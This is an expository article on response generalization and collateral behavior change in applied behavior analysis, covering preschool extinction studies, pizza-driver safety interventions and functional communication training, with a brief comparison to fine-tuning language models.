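# Response generalization and collateral change in untrained behavior

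## One treated behavior and the changes around it

Behavior analysis is the branch of psychology that studies how the consequences of an action change the likelihood that a person or animal will repeat it. Applied behavior analysts use its principles to treat problems in schools, clinics and homes. They usually pick one behavior to strengthen or weaken, but other, untreated behaviors often change along with it. Some of these changes are helpful, and others are unwelcome or harmful. A child who learns to pronounce a few words correctly may begin to pronounce other words correctly too, while a pupil who no longer gets what he wants by kicking classmates may start to hit himself. Psychologists were reporting both kinds of change by the early 1970s, and they have argued since about when to expect them and what causes them. A related question has come up for language models, the programs behind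 chatbots, because training them on one subject can change their answers on many others.

In an early report, *Side effects of extinction procedures in a remedial preschool*, Sajwaj, Twardosz and Burke (1972) describe a young boy with an intellectual disability who talked to his teacher excessively. During free play, the teacher began to ignore conversations he started, and he started fewer of them. He also became more sociable toward the other children and played less with what the paper classed as girls' toys. In group academics, a separate part of the school day, his appropriate behavior declined and his disruptions increased.

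In a second study, the teacher praised the boy's talk with other children in some periods and ignored it in others. He talked with them more when she praised it. While she was ignoring it, his disruptions in group academics again rose and his appropriate behavior dropped. This time, though, he played more with the girls' toys.

Toy play decreased when the teacher ignored his talk in the first study and increased when she did so in the second, so ignoring alone does not predict the change. In both studies, toy play moved in the opposite direction from his interaction with other children, falling when he mixed with them more and rising when he talked to them less. Perhaps the two competed for his time. Disruptions, by contrast, rose both times the teacher withdrew her attention, whichever kind of talk she was ignoring.

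Sajwaj and colleagues regarded a boy's use of girls' toys as a problem, a judgment that has dated badly, and finally used timeout (a short loss of access to attention and activities after each offense) to stop both the toy play and the disruptions. They concluded that a teacher can control unwanted side effects with the same techniques that produced them. That conclusion is practical, but it does not explain why the boy disrupted lessons because his teacher stopped chatting with him at playtime.

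### The terms

The boy's talking was operant behavior, which is behavior whose frequency depends on its past consequences. In reinforcement, a consequence follows a behavior and makes it more frequent. The teacher's replies had presumably been reinforcing the boy's talking for some time. Extinction is the withholding of the consequence that has maintained a behavior. *Developing a technology for the use of operant extinction in clinical settings* (Lerman and Iwata, 1996) describes it as ending the reinforcement contingency behind a response. A contingency is an if-then relation, such as "if he speaks, she answers."

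Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that a response used to produce, so ignoring a behavior is not always extinction, though people often equate the two. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a reply to critics of treatments based on applied behavior analysis, stresses this functional definition. Ignoring a chatty child is extinction if the teacher's attention kept him chatting. But if another child shouts because shouting gets him out of arithmetic, a teacher who ignores the shouting and lets him skip the arithmetic is not using extinction and may well be reinforcing the shouting.

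Punishment, in the technical sense, means that a consequence follows a behavior and makes it less frequent. Behavior analysts usually class timeout as punishment. Unlike extinction, which removes the reward the behavior used to produce, punishment adds a new consequence and may leave that reward in place.

The target behavior is the one a treatment or training procedure is meant to change. A collateral change is any change, good or bad, in a behavior the procedure did not target. Both labels depend on the procedure, not on the behavior itself. In the first preschool study, the change in the boy's sociability with other children was collateral, and in the second, his talk with them was the target.

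Analysts run a functional analysis to find out which consequence maintains a behavior. They set up several conditions with different consequences for the behavior. In one, the adult attends to the child each time the behavior occurs. In another, each occurrence earns a break from work. In a control condition, attention and play are freely available and nobody makes demands. If the behavior is frequent in the attention condition and rare in the others, attention probably maintains it. Practitioners need to identify the maintaining consequence before they use extinction, so *Extinction Brief Packet* (Morin, 2024), a guide for people who work with autistic learners, uses a functional assessment to identify what to withhold.

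A functional analysis can test only behaviors that occur during it, so it can miss others that change with treatment. Heinicke (2011), in *The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes*, explains that when one form of behavior is very good at getting a result, observers may never see the other forms that would get it too. *Extinction Effects During Assessment and Treatment of Behavior Disorders in Applied Settings* (1998), a University of North Texas thesis, describes two elementary school boys with this pattern. Teachers had reported several problem behaviors for each boy, but only one appeared during the functional analysis. When the experimenter put that one on extinction, other inappropriate forms emerged. Testing every form beforehand is also difficult. Heinicke notes that multiple functional analyses take a long time, and that the delay may be unacceptable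 when the behavior is dangerous.

### Tying a collateral change to the treatment

A boy who becomes disruptive in the week when his teacher starts ignoring him may be getting sick. To rule out such coincidences with a single child, behavior analysts rely mainly on two experimental designs. *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis* (Baer, Wolf and Risley, 1968) describes both in the first volume of the field's journal.

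In the reversal design, the experimenter measures the behavior until it is stable, then introduces the treatment and keeps measuring. If the behavior changes, the experimenter withdraws or alters the treatment to see whether the change disappears, then restores the treatment to see whether the change returns. The design can also test effects on untreated behavior. If an observer records disruptions throughout, and they rise each time the treatment is introduced and fall each time it is withdrawn, another cause, such as an illness or a new classmate, would have to come and go on the same schedule to explain the pattern. The second preschool study alternated praise and ignoring in this way, so it gives good grounds for attributing the disruptions to what the teacher did.

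Reversals have limits, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. A school or family may refuse to bring a problem back just to prove that the treatment worked. Useful behavior also tends to gain other sources of reinforcement. A shy child who starts talking to other children because a teacher praises it may come to enjoy their company and keep talking after the praise stops. The experimenter then sees no reversal, although the treatment started the change. The same can happen with collateral improvements, so a failure to reverse is weak evidence that the treatment did not cause them. The boy's talk with other children did rise and fall with the teacher's praise, which suggests that it still depended on her at that stage.

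A multiple-baseline design tests a treatment without withdrawing it. The experimenter records several behaviors at once, treats the first and watches the rest. If only the treated behavior changes, the experimenter treats the second, then the third. If each behavior changes only after the experimenter treats it, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Collateral change is a problem for this version of the design, which depends on untreated behaviors staying the same. A single such change might also be a coincidence. The usual remedy is to stagger the treatment across people or settings. An experimenter might treat the same target in three children, starting in different weeks, and record the same untreated behavior in all of them. If that behavior changes in each child soon after that child's treatment starts, the treatment is the likely cause. An experimenter can also extend the sequence,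 as in the North Texas thesis, where each new problem behavior was put on extinction in turn while the earlier and later ones were tracked.

Baer and colleagues decline to say how many reversals or baselines are enough, leaving that to the judgment of the audience. But they insist on asking whose behavior has changed. In their example, a hospital patient seldom dresses himself. Staff introduce a penalty for failing to dress within half an hour of waking, and he begins to dress. However, the attendant, who used to dress him straight away, now has to wait half an hour. The patient might always have dressed himself if given that time.

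The same caution applies to the preschool study, where the teacher's behavior changed before the boy's did. Both designs can show that the treatment caused a collateral change, but neither shows that the decline of the target behavior caused it. The boy's disruptions might have increased because he talked less, or directly because he got less attention. In the second case, they would have increased even if he had kept talking just as much. Sajwaj and colleagues leaned toward this broader kind of explanation. As Heinicke describes it, treating one behavior changes the whole system of contingencies around a child, so his other behaviors have new consequences. A boy who talks less with the teacher spends more time near other children, who respond to him. A boy who gets less of the teacher's attention may find that disrupting a lesson still gets it. Both explanations fit the results, but confirming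 the second would require a functional analysis of the disruptions.

### Other places and other behaviors

An example from Baer and colleagues separates stimulus generalization from response generalization, which are easy to confuse. A therapist improves a child's articulation of certain words in a clinic. If the child then says those words clearly at home and at school, this is stimulus generalization, because the trained behavior occurs outside the training situation. If the child also begins to articulate words the therapist never worked on, this is response generalization, because untrained forms of the behavior have become more likely.

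Generalization cannot be taken for granted. A teaching example in Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* describes autistic children who had learned to answer questions correctly at school but could not answer the same types of question when their parents asked them at home. After their parents learned the training procedure and used it at home, the children improved there too, and later answered grandparents and others who had never trained them.

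The changes in the preschool boy do not fit either term well. Disrupting a lesson is not really a form of conversation, and his disruptions increased while his conversation decreased. The disruptions also happened in a part of the day when the treatment was not running. Collateral change is the broader term, and it covers such cases without implying that the behaviors resemble one another or change in the same direction.

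### Why the field began to watch untreated behavior

Behavior analysts had two reasons to look beyond the target behavior, one hopeful and one worried. The hopeful reason was the criterion of generality in Baer and colleagues' 1968 paper. They held that a behavior change has generality if it lasts over time, appears in a variety of environments or extends to a variety of related behaviors, and that applied research should examine this explicitly. They did not expect generality to occur automatically. They suggest that a child might have 15 ways of annoying his parents, and that eliminating the most common one could leave the other 14 in full strength. If the parents then treat the next four and the last ten disappear without treatment, the technique has proved valuable, because treating five behaviors has eliminated 15. The parents would know this only if they had also tracked the ten untreated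 behaviors. Baer and colleagues concluded that behavior analysts should program generality rather than wait for it or complain when it does not occur.

In this account, spread is mostly desirable, and there is little about treatments that improve their target but make something else worse. *Some still-current dimensions of applied behavior analysis* (Baer, Wolf and Risley, 1987) later used the phrase "appropriately generalized outcomes", in which "appropriately" implies that some spread is unwelcome.

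The worry came from ecology. In *Behavioral technology and behavioral ecology*, Willems (1974) argued that environment, organism and behavior are interdependent, so a simple intervention can have wide-ranging unintended effects. He wanted behavior analysts to think of a child's repertoire somewhat like a pond, where removing one species can affect the others. Willems advised monitoring a person's other problem behaviors while treating one of them. According to Heinicke, the speculation about shifting contingencies in the preschool study helped to prompt this advice. Willems also called for joint research between ecologists and behavior analysts, who he thought shared some basic values and assumptions. Baer replied in the same issue of the journal with *A note on the absence of a Santa Claus in any known ecosystem* (1974).

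Willems made a good argument that unintended effects are possible, but only counting them can show how common they are and how often they do harm, and the counts so far are incomplete. Nearly four decades after Willems, Heinicke observed that researchers and practitioners typically treated the most severe problem first and did not often measure the milder ones at the same time.

Developers of language models also have to decide what to measure. A language model is a program that writes by calculating how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow the text so far, choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The calculation uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, which developers first set by training the program on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks, and it shifts those numbers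 to make the wanted kind of output more likely. Because the model uses the same numbers to answer on every other subject, fine-tuning for one task can change answers that the developers did not intend to train.

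## Untrained forms of a trained behavior

In response generalization, reinforcing one form of behavior makes a related, untrained form more likely, as with the unpracticed words of the child in the speech clinic. The improvement in those words would not count if the therapist had praised the child for them too, because she would have been training them. It also would not count if the child's speech was getting better anyway, as young children's speech does, because the training was not the cause. The new form must also become more frequent, so a decrease, such as the drop in the preschool boy's toy play, is a collateral change but not response generalization.

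"Related" is hard to define. A therapist who wants to know which unpracticed words will improve, if any, needs to know what makes two behaviors related. Behavior analysts have given two main answers, that the behaviors have a similar form or that they have the same consequence, and have often used one term for both.

### Likeness of form and shared consequences

B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who founded behavior analysis, held that reinforcing one response also strengthens others that share elements with it, an effect he called "induction." A rat that gets food for pressing a lever with its right paw will probably press more with its left paw too, and will sometimes press harder or longer than it needs to. No two presses are identical, so the food always strengthens a range of movements around the one that produced it. Trainers rely on this when they teach a new skill. They reinforce a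 rough attempt, wait for a variant closer to the goal, and reinforce that one. If induction were the whole explanation, the forms most like the trained one would strengthen the most, and quite different forms would not strengthen at all.

A functional response class is a set of behaviors that the same consequence maintains, regardless of their topography, or physical form. For example, a thirsty child can get juice by saying "juice", pointing at the refrigerator or pulling her father's sleeve, so these behaviors belong to the same class.

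Responses often have only one of the two ties, a similar movement or a shared result. Ringing a doorbell and pressing an elevator button are nearly the same movement with different results, while ringing the bell and shouting through the mail slot are different movements that both bring someone to the door. For the child in the clinic, "sun" and "sock" have both ties, since they begin with the same tongue movement and pronouncing either one clearly gets him understood. When an unpracticed word improves, the therapist cannot tell which tie was responsible unless she tests words that share only one.

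Under induction, neighboring forms should increase together, whereas a shared consequence is a reason to expect only that two behaviors will be linked, not that both will increase. On a hot day, when juice is worth more to the child, she may ask, point and pull more often. But if her father responds faster to words than to sleeve-pulling, she may give up pulling, because one request is enough to get the juice.

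### Behavior, setting, person and time

Many applied researchers use "generalization" more loosely than this. In an influential 1977 review, Stokes and Baer counted as generalization any relevant behavior that occurs outside the training conditions, whether the people, settings, behaviors or time differ, as long as nobody has arranged the same events there as in training. They allowed some extra work in the new conditions if it took clearly less work than training all over again. Their purpose was practical, as it was for the criterion of generality that Baer had helped to set in 1968. Used this way, the word refers to an outcome, whatever process produced it. A child's clear speech at home counts as generalization whether he speaks clearly because home resembles the clinic, because his parents respond to clear speech, or because he reminds himself.

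Drabman, Hammer and Rosenbaum (1979) turned this broad notion into what they called a generalization map. It classifies a change by whether the behavior, the setting and the person differ from those treated, and whether the treatment has ended, which gives sixteen possible combinations. If the clinic child pronounces unpracticed words well during his sessions, only the behavior differs. If he does so at home, the setting differs too, and if he still does so there a year after the last session, time differs as well. If his younger sister picks up his clearer speech, the change has spread to another person.

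The map also covers changes that fall outside response generalization. The preschool boy's toy play changed during the treated free-play period, so only the behavior differed, while his disruptions in group academics differed in setting too. But classifying a change this way does not explain it, because two changes can be in the same cell even if one was produced by similar form and the other by a shared consequence.

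Another easily confused term is "generalized responding." Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984), in *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, use it for newly learned responses that people make in situations where those responses were not trained, and they warn that it "shares only semantic similarity" with response generalization. They focus on which features of a situation control the response. On their approach, the clinic child speaks well at home if the training brought his speech under the control of a feature that home and clinic share.

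### Responses that nobody had reinforced

Several early experiments tested whether training can strengthen a response that has never been reinforced. In 1967 Baer, Peterson and Sherman worked with children with severe intellectual disabilities who did not imitate other people. An experimenter said "do this", performed an action such as raising an arm, guided the child through the same action and gave food for it, then gradually withdrew the guidance. The first actions took a great deal of training, but later the children copied new ones the first time they saw them. The children also kept copying some actions that the experimenters never reinforced, as long as they received food for copying others. When the experimenters instead gave food after periods without imitation, the children stopped copying both sorts of action. They copied both again when the experimenters went back to giving food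 for imitation.

Simple induction does not explain this well, because tapping a table does not look much like raising an arm, and reinforcing one should have little effect on the other. The trained and untrained actions were alike in that each matched what the adult had just done. Researchers call the result generalized imitation and treat "doing what the model does" as a response class of its own. A more modest reading is that the children had not worked out which actions were reinforced. The adult, the room and the words "do this" were the same each time, and a child lost very little by copying everything. On either reading, reinforcement for some actions maintained others that had never been reinforced.

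Horner and colleagues report that Garcia, Baer and Firestone (1971) trained subjects to imitate some movements and some vocal sounds. The subjects then copied untrained examples of the kind they had been trained in, but not of the other kind. If imitation had been a single response class from the start, training in movements should also have led them to imitate sounds. Generalization evidently depended on form, though a broad likeness was enough, such as both actions being movements of the body.

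Guess and colleagues (1968) taught a girl with a severe intellectual disability to name one object in the singular and a pair of the same objects in the plural, reinforcing correct answers. She then used the plural for pairs of other objects whose plurals nobody had taught her. She might already have half known this from hearing people talk, so the experimenters reversed the lesson, reinforcing plurals for single objects and singulars for pairs. She began to name new objects by the reversed rule. When they restored ordinary English, she named new objects correctly again.

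The reversal is the persuasive part of the experiment, because the girl could not have learned from her surroundings to call one cup "cups". Her new answers must have depended on the training she was getting at the time. However, the experiment mixes stimulus generalization with response generalization, since each new pair of objects was an unfamiliar stimulus and each new plural was an unpracticed word. Speaking any language requires both at once, which may be why they are hard to separate in a child's speech.

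Goetz and Baer (1973) reinforced novelty itself. A teacher sat with preschool children while they built with blocks. In some sessions she praised each form, such as an arch or a ramp, the first time the child made it that day, and in others she praised only repetitions. When she praised variety, the children built more varied structures than when she praised repetition, and they produced more forms that had not appeared in any earlier session.

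Praise for arches may explain a child's second arch, since the teacher praised the first, but it cannot explain the first. Only first appearances are therefore clean evidence about unreinforced responses. They show that reinforcement can strengthen a property, in this case being different from what came before, and that forms with this property can then appear without having been reinforced themselves. The first arch could not have been predicted from similarity of form or from a shared past consequence.

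This kind of spread is not automatic. Horner and colleagues describe students with severe intellectual disabilities who learned to work vending machines by pushing a button. When a machine had a lever to pull, they pushed the lever. Another group practiced only with a large Phillips screwdriver, which works even when handled clumsily, and then made repeated errors on a job that required a small slotted one. They did better after training with screwdrivers of different types and sizes. Both tasks called for a variation on a practiced movement, where induction should help most. Evidently, teachers have to include the variations they want, or at least a fair sample of them, in the training.

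### The pizza drivers

It is fairly clear what the trained and untrained responses in these experiments had in common, but much less clear in a series of studies of pizza delivery drivers. The series began with a campaign to get drivers at two stores to wear safety belts. Ludwig and Geller (1991) report in *Improving the driving practices of pizza deliverers* that the drivers' belt use rose 143 percent and their turn signal use rose 25 percent. Neither behavior changed among drivers at a third store without the campaign, or among customers driving to the stores.

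*One safe behavior can lead to another* (Geller, 2000), an article for safety managers, describes the campaign. The drivers attended an hour-long meeting about safety belts, signed cards promising to buckle up for two months, and entered a draw for a $20 sweatshirt. They also decided to put up reminder signs and have dispatchers remind them before deliveries. Nobody mentioned turn signals. Geller and Ludwig concluded that the campaign had given drivers a sense of control, commitment and ownership, and that this carried over to signaling. But every driver at the two stores received every part of the campaign, so the results could not show which part mattered.

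Ludwig's doctoral research, published as a journal article in 1997, tried to get drivers to stop completely at the intersection outside their store. Geller, Clarke and Ludwig describe the study in *An Evaluation of Behavior-Based Interventions To Increase Safe Driving*. Hidden observers also recorded seat belt and turn signal use, which the program did not address. At one store, the drivers discussed the benefits of stopping and chose a group goal of 75 percent complete stops. A week later, drivers at a second store heard the same information in a lecture, and management assigned them the first group's goal. A third store received no intervention.

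For the next four weeks, a poster in each of the two stores displayed invented figures for the drivers' performance. The researchers picked the figures at random between 78 and 90 percent and used the same ones at both stores, so that differences in feedback could not explain a difference in driving. Geller's article for managers leaves this out and describes the figures as the managers' own observations.

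Observers saw 324 drivers, but the statistical analysis covers only the 40 whom they saw at least six times in each of three phases: before the program, during it, and in the weeks just after the posters came down. Twenty of these had taken part in setting the goal, eleven had received it from management, and nine worked at the comparison store. The table gives Geller and colleagues' results. A p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually require it to be below .05.

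| Behavior | Drivers who chose the goal | Drivers given the goal | Did the groups change differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stops (target) | Increased | Increased | Not shown, all three stores compared (p > .10) |
| Turn signals | Increased | No significant change | Yes, the two goal groups compared (p < .05) |
| Safety belts | Increased | No significant change | Not shown, the two goal groups compared (p = .15) |

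This experiment is usually summarized as showing that both methods improved the target behavior and only participation improved the others. The turn-signal results support the claim about the other behaviors. The evidence for belts is weaker because use increased significantly in the participation group and not in the assigned group, but the difference between the groups was not significant. With only eleven drivers in the assigned group, a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. Stops, the target behavior, increased in both goal groups when each was tested alone, but the analysis did not establish that the three stores changed differently over time.

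Geller and colleagues' tests show no significant change in belt or signal use among the drivers with the assigned goal. Yet they describe "sustained decreases" in both and suggest that these drivers resented being told what to do. Elsewhere in the report, they say that assigned goals had no effect on untargeted behavior, which fits their figures better.

Even with more drivers, each method would have been used at only one store. The effect of participation therefore could not be separated from other differences between the stores, including the managers, the traffic and the mix of staff. Staggering the start by one week does little to fix this. The experiment would be more convincing if several stores had used each method.

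Other studies in the series fit the pattern less well. In one, two stores put a notice in drivers' pay envelopes saying that company policy required them to signal at every intersection. Signaling rose a little. At one store, belt use fell from 74 percent to 59 percent after the first notice and recovered to 70 percent after the second. Belt use at the other store fell and recovered similarly. Geller and colleagues again suggest that belt use fell because drivers resented being controlled. That may be so, but the second notice should have annoyed them at least as much as the first, and belt use rose after it.

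In another study the drivers chose a group goal for turn signals, much as the participating drivers had chosen one for stops. If participation makes safe driving spread, belt use and complete stops should have increased too, but overall neither changed. Stops increased only when the researchers separated turns made in traffic from those made on an empty road. With traffic present, complete stops at one store rose from 18 percent at the start to 34 percent once the poster showed each driver's own score. The effect may be real, since signaling and stopping matter more when other cars are around, but it appeared only after the data were split and needs to be replicated.

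Risk homeostasis theory predicts the opposite of response generalization. It holds that people accept a certain level of risk, so when one precaution makes them feel safer, they become less careful in some other way. Geller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Streff and Geller in which people drove a go-cart for fifteen laps without a safety belt and then fifteen with one. They sped up after buckling up, compared with people who wore the belt for all thirty laps. Geller and colleagues present this as an exception and say that community and laboratory studies have found little support for the theory. Still, it means that calling two behaviors "safe" is not enough to predict whether an increase in one will raise or lower the other.

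### Is safe driving one response class?

Geller and colleagues define response generalization as an increase in several members of a functional response class after treatment of one of them, and they give safe driving as an example. In the 1997 experiment, however, they use a looser definition that covers any change in an untargeted behavior during a program aimed at another. Under this definition, the behaviors need not share a consequence and the untargeted behavior need not increase. Most of the argument that followed was about the difference between these two definitions.

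The behaviors in a functional class share a consequence, and it is not obvious what that would be for safe driving. A seat belt protects the driver in a crash, a signal warns other people, and a full stop may prevent a collision or a ticket. These consequences are all rare, and a driver can skip all three precautions for months without a crash or a ticket. The manager's approval might be a shared consequence, but in the 1997 experiment the manager tracked only stops. No one ran a functional analysis to test whether the behaviors had a consequence in common.

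The observations offer an indirect check, because in a later study the researchers calculated how strongly the three behaviors were correlated before any treatment. The correlation was .30 between belt use and signaling and .34 between stopping and signaling, which means that the first pair shared about 9 percent of their variation and the second about 12 percent. Drivers who signaled were therefore somewhat more likely to wear a belt and to stop, but signaling was a weak predictor of either.

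In the same study, drivers were then offered prizes for complete stops at one store and for turn signals at the other. At each store the rewarded behavior increased, while the behavior rewarded at the other store did not change with the program. If stopping and signaling belonged to a single response class, they should have increased together. The report's summary nonetheless lists this program among those that improved untargeted driving, so seat belt use may have risen.

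Another study shows how broadly the word "generalization" can be applied. Pizza delivery drivers at one store promoted safety belts to their customers, with reminder cards on the pizza boxes and a discount for any customer who asked the dispatcher to tell the driver to buckle up. The drivers' own belt use rose from 57 to 75 percent, and their signaling from 55 to 66 percent. Months later the figures were still 74 and 63 percent, but by then only about a quarter of the drivers who had taken part still worked there. On the generalization map of Drabman and colleagues, signaling at that point differed from the original treatment in behavior, time and, for many drivers, person. Reinforcing one person's response cannot strengthen a different response in someone who arrives later. Geller and colleagues suggest that the store had developed its own customs and prompts, which is a sensible explanation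 but has little to do with response generalization in the strict sense.

### The 2001 dispute

The argument over the label intensified at a 2001 meeting of the International Association for Behavior Analysis and continued in three articles in the *Journal of Organizational Behavior Management*. Houchins and Boyce used the pizza studies as their example of safety researchers misusing the term. They relied on Stokes and Baer's work and on older research on induction, and they worried that imprecise language would isolate safety research from the rest of behavior analysis. Their complaint makes sense by the standard of induction. Buckling a belt, pushing a lever beside the steering wheel and pressing a brake pedal share almost no movements, so the effects of reinforcing one could not spread to the others through similarity of form.

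Austin and Wilson agreed that researchers were overusing the label, though not for the same reasons. They preferred "behavioral covariation" as the general name for behaviors that change together, and treated response generalization as only one of at least six types. Examples from ordinary work show how the types differ:

- Response generalization proper is the narrow case. A clerk whom the manager praises for greeting customers with "good morning" may start to say "good afternoon" and "hello there" as well.
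- Physiological relations link behaviors through the body. A typist who learns to sit upright will probably hold her neck straighter too, because the one posture makes the other easier.
- The target behavior can occasion a related one, meaning that it sets up the cue for it. A driver who comes to a full stop has time to look around, sees a cyclist and signals.
- The target behavior can reinforce a related one. If waiters earn a bonus for selling desserts, they may clear the dinner plates faster, because clearing the table gives them the chance to sell.
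- The same reinforcing stimulus can maintain both behaviors. A supervisor's thanks may keep a mechanic wearing safety glasses and also keep him putting his tools away.
- Verbal relations tie behaviors together through words. A driver who has talked about stops as a part of "safe driving", and who applies the same phrase to belts, may start to buckle up although nobody has praised him for it.

Evidence can distinguish the types on the list. If a full stop gives drivers the occasion to signal, signaling should improve mainly on trips when they stop completely. A full stop cannot explain an increase in belt use, since drivers normally buckle up before they reach the intersection. If the manager's approval maintained all three behaviors, all three should weaken when he stopped giving it. If the relation is verbal, the way people talk about the target should matter, and the 1997 experiment comes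 closest to testing that. Drivers in the discussion had to produce reasons for stopping, and most reasons for stopping are also reasons for signaling. Drivers at the lecture heard the same reasons but may not have put them into their own words.

The researchers who ran the studies had already offered explanations that fit Austin and Wilson's verbal type fairly well. Geller and colleagues propose that drivers follow personal rules about driving, and that participation activated these rules. In an article for managers, Geller explains the effect through commitment, arguing that people who believe in the purpose of a safety program see little sense in being safe in only one respect. To that extent, the two sides disagreed about what to call the effect, although neither had measured the rules. The researchers inferred them from the change in driving that the rules were supposed to explain.

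Ludwig (2002) defended the label in *On the Necessity of Structure in an Arbitrary World*. He accepted that the term was poorly defined and had caused years of controversy, but he wanted to repair it. He distinguished response generalization from both covariation and induction, then redefined it in terms of response classes and concurrent schedules of reinforcement. Schedules are concurrent when two or more sources of reinforcement are available at once and a person divides his behavior among them. For a delivery driver approaching an intersection, rolling through the stop sign saves a few seconds, stopping may please the manager, and not using the seat belt or turn signal saves a little effort. A program that increases reinforcement for one careful act could shift the balance between careful and hurried driving as a whole. The matching law, a formula that relates an option's share of behavior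 to its share of reinforcement, gives a way to calculate such shifts.

This approach has an advantage over induction because it can connect behaviors that look nothing alike. It can also account for decreases, since time and effort spent on one behavior are not available for another. But to predict whether a behavior will increase or decrease, a researcher has to know what reinforcement each option produces and which options belong together, and the pizza studies measured neither. The definitions are also inconsistent, since Geller and colleagues had defined response generalization as spread within a functional class, whereas Ludwig describes the troublesome results as changes outside the class that the program targeted. The earlier definition covers turn signals only if they were in the same class as stops. If they were not, researchers using Ludwig's definition have to explain how reinforcement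 for one class strengthens another.

All the broad definitions invite circular reasoning. If signaling increases along with stopping, a researcher can conclude that the two form a class and then cite the class to explain why they increased together. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of the relation other than the increase itself. The imitation study had ample evidence of this kind, because every untrained action visibly matched a model and matching earned the food. The girl's untaught plurals also followed the rule that the experimenters were reinforcing, even when it reversed the English rule.

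Response generalization is an increase in an untrained form of behavior caused by reinforcing a related form. The two forms must be related by similarity of form, by a property that the training reinforced, or by membership in the same functional class, and there must be independent evidence of that relation. The increase in drivers' turn signal use does not meet this standard yet. It was a collateral change, and together with the increase in stops it was an instance of response covariation, in which two or more behaviors change together, in the same or opposite directions, although only one was treated.

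## Problem behaviors that earn the same consequence

Researchers who treat severe problem behavior often test whether different behaviors earn the same consequence, because they plan treatment around the result. The pizza studies lacked this test. If a functional analysis shows that a boy both shouts and hits to get attention, researchers have independent evidence that the two behaviors belong to one functional response class before either behavior changes.

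### Three ways to get a teacher's attention

A pupil who wants his teacher to come over can get her attention by shouting, hitting the child beside him or raising his hand. He mostly shouts, because it takes little effort and she always responds. Hitting works just as reliably, but the other child may hit back. Raising his hand works only if she is looking, which in a busy room is perhaps one time in five.

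Suppose the teacher starts to ignore the shouting. This puts only one member of the response class on extinction. The pupil still wants her attention, and he can still get it by raising his hand or by hitting. He may raise his hand more if she notices it quickly, but otherwise hitting is more likely to work. She can't ignore hitting, because someone would get hurt, so it will keep earning her attention. The treatment may therefore reduce the shouting but make the classroom more dangerous.

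Suppose instead that she answers his raised hand at once, every time. He can now get her attention as reliably as by hitting, without the drawbacks, and both hitting and shouting may decline even though she has worked only on hand-raising. May Institute's *Reduce problem behaviors by teaching replacement behaviors* recommends this approach for a person who screams for attention. The adults ignore the screams, and the person learns that raising a hand or tapping someone on the shoulder gets more attention than screaming.

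She could also visit his desk every few minutes regardless of what he does. He would then have less reason to shout, hit or raise his hand, so he might do all three less often.

Untreated behaviors can therefore increase or decrease, depending on whether the treatment stops one behavior from earning the consequence, offers a better way to earn it, or provides it regardless of behavior.

One behavior can also belong to two classes. *Multiple functions of problem behaviors* (Day, Horner and O'Neill, 1994) describes three people with severe intellectual disabilities who injured themselves or attacked others. The behavior got them out of a difficult task in one condition and got them things they liked in another, and both consequences maintained it in all three people. If the pupil hits to avoid arithmetic as well as to get attention, a prompt response to his raised hand addresses only the hitting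 for attention.

### Teaching a request

In 1985 Carr and Durand published the study that gave functional communication training its name. They worked with children with developmental disabilities who had tantrums, hit others or hurt themselves. They varied how much attention the adults gave and how hard the tasks were, to find out when each child misbehaved. Then they taught the children to ask for what they seemed to be missing. A child who misbehaved when adults paid him little attention learned to ask "Am I doing good work?", which brought praise, and one who misbehaved during hard tasks learned to say "I don't understand", which brought help.

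Problem behavior dropped when the phrase suited the child's reason for misbehaving. The researchers also taught phrases that did not suit it, such as a request for praise for a child who had trouble with hard tasks, and these did not reduce the problem. If the children had improved only because they were busy talking or because adults were answering them more, either kind of phrase should have helped.

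Carr built a general argument on this in a 1988 chapter, *Functional equivalence as a mechanism of response generalization*. Two behaviors are functionally equivalent if they produce the same consequence. A request that is equivalent to screaming, biting and throwing competes with all three, even if the therapist meant to replace only the biting. Improvement can therefore spread among behaviors that look nothing alike.

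Carr's title calls this response generalization. By the stricter definition it is response covariation, because the untreated behaviors became less frequent. His account predicts that the improvement should reach only the behaviors that earn the same consequence. The driving studies gave no basis for such a prediction. A boy who learns to ask for a break may stop throwing and biting if both used to earn him breaks, but keep pulling hair if that gets him a toy.

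Behaviors can be called functionally equivalent even when their consequences differ, though. Saying "I don't understand" brought help with a hard task, yet it worked for children who may have wanted to get out of the task. Perhaps help and escape were both acceptable ways to end the difficulty. Analysts have to judge which consequences count as the same, so they have some room to define the class to fit the results.

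Therapists now usually combine the request with extinction. In the treatment sessions in *Cortisol as a Biomarker for Stress During the Assessment and Treatment*, destructive behavior no longer earned anything, while asking for a break earned a break and asking for an iPad earned the iPad. One participant got either for 30 seconds, and the other got either for two minutes. The researchers then ran a reversal, in which destructive behavior earned both again.

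Extinction often matters because a new request has to compete with a problem behavior that may have worked for years. Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002), in *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, taught requests to three people while their problem behavior was still reinforced some of the time. For two of them, training was most effective when the researchers also put the problem behavior on extinction, physically blocked it, or did both.

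The improvement also depends on the request continuing to work. *Relative effects of four resurgence-mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* reports that communication training reduced destructive behavior regardless of the rate of reinforcement or the amount of treatment. The researchers then introduced extinction to see how much of the destructive behavior would return, an effect called resurgence. In school, the likely equivalent of this extinction is a substitute teacher who does not know what a pupil's request card means.

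### Blocking one behavior or replacing them all

Sprague and Horner (1992), in *Covariation Within Functional Response Classes*, compared treatments of one behavior in a response class with treatments meant to reduce every behavior in the class. The two pupils they studied had severe intellectual disabilities and were both adolescents, according to Heinicke. Each had several problem behaviors, which the researchers analyzed in detail before the comparison.

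The researchers tried blocking a single problem behavior, reprimanding the pupil for it, or both. When they blocked only one behavior in the response class, one or more of the others increased. When they instead taught one pupil a request that had the same function as his problem behaviors, all the behaviors in the class declined. The other pupil's problem behaviors also declined when the teacher gave him extra help during lessons, before any trouble started.

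The worked case would lead one to expect these increases. Blocking stops a pupil from getting the consequence in one way, but he still wants it just as much. A reprimand has the further weakness that it may reward a pupil who wants attention.

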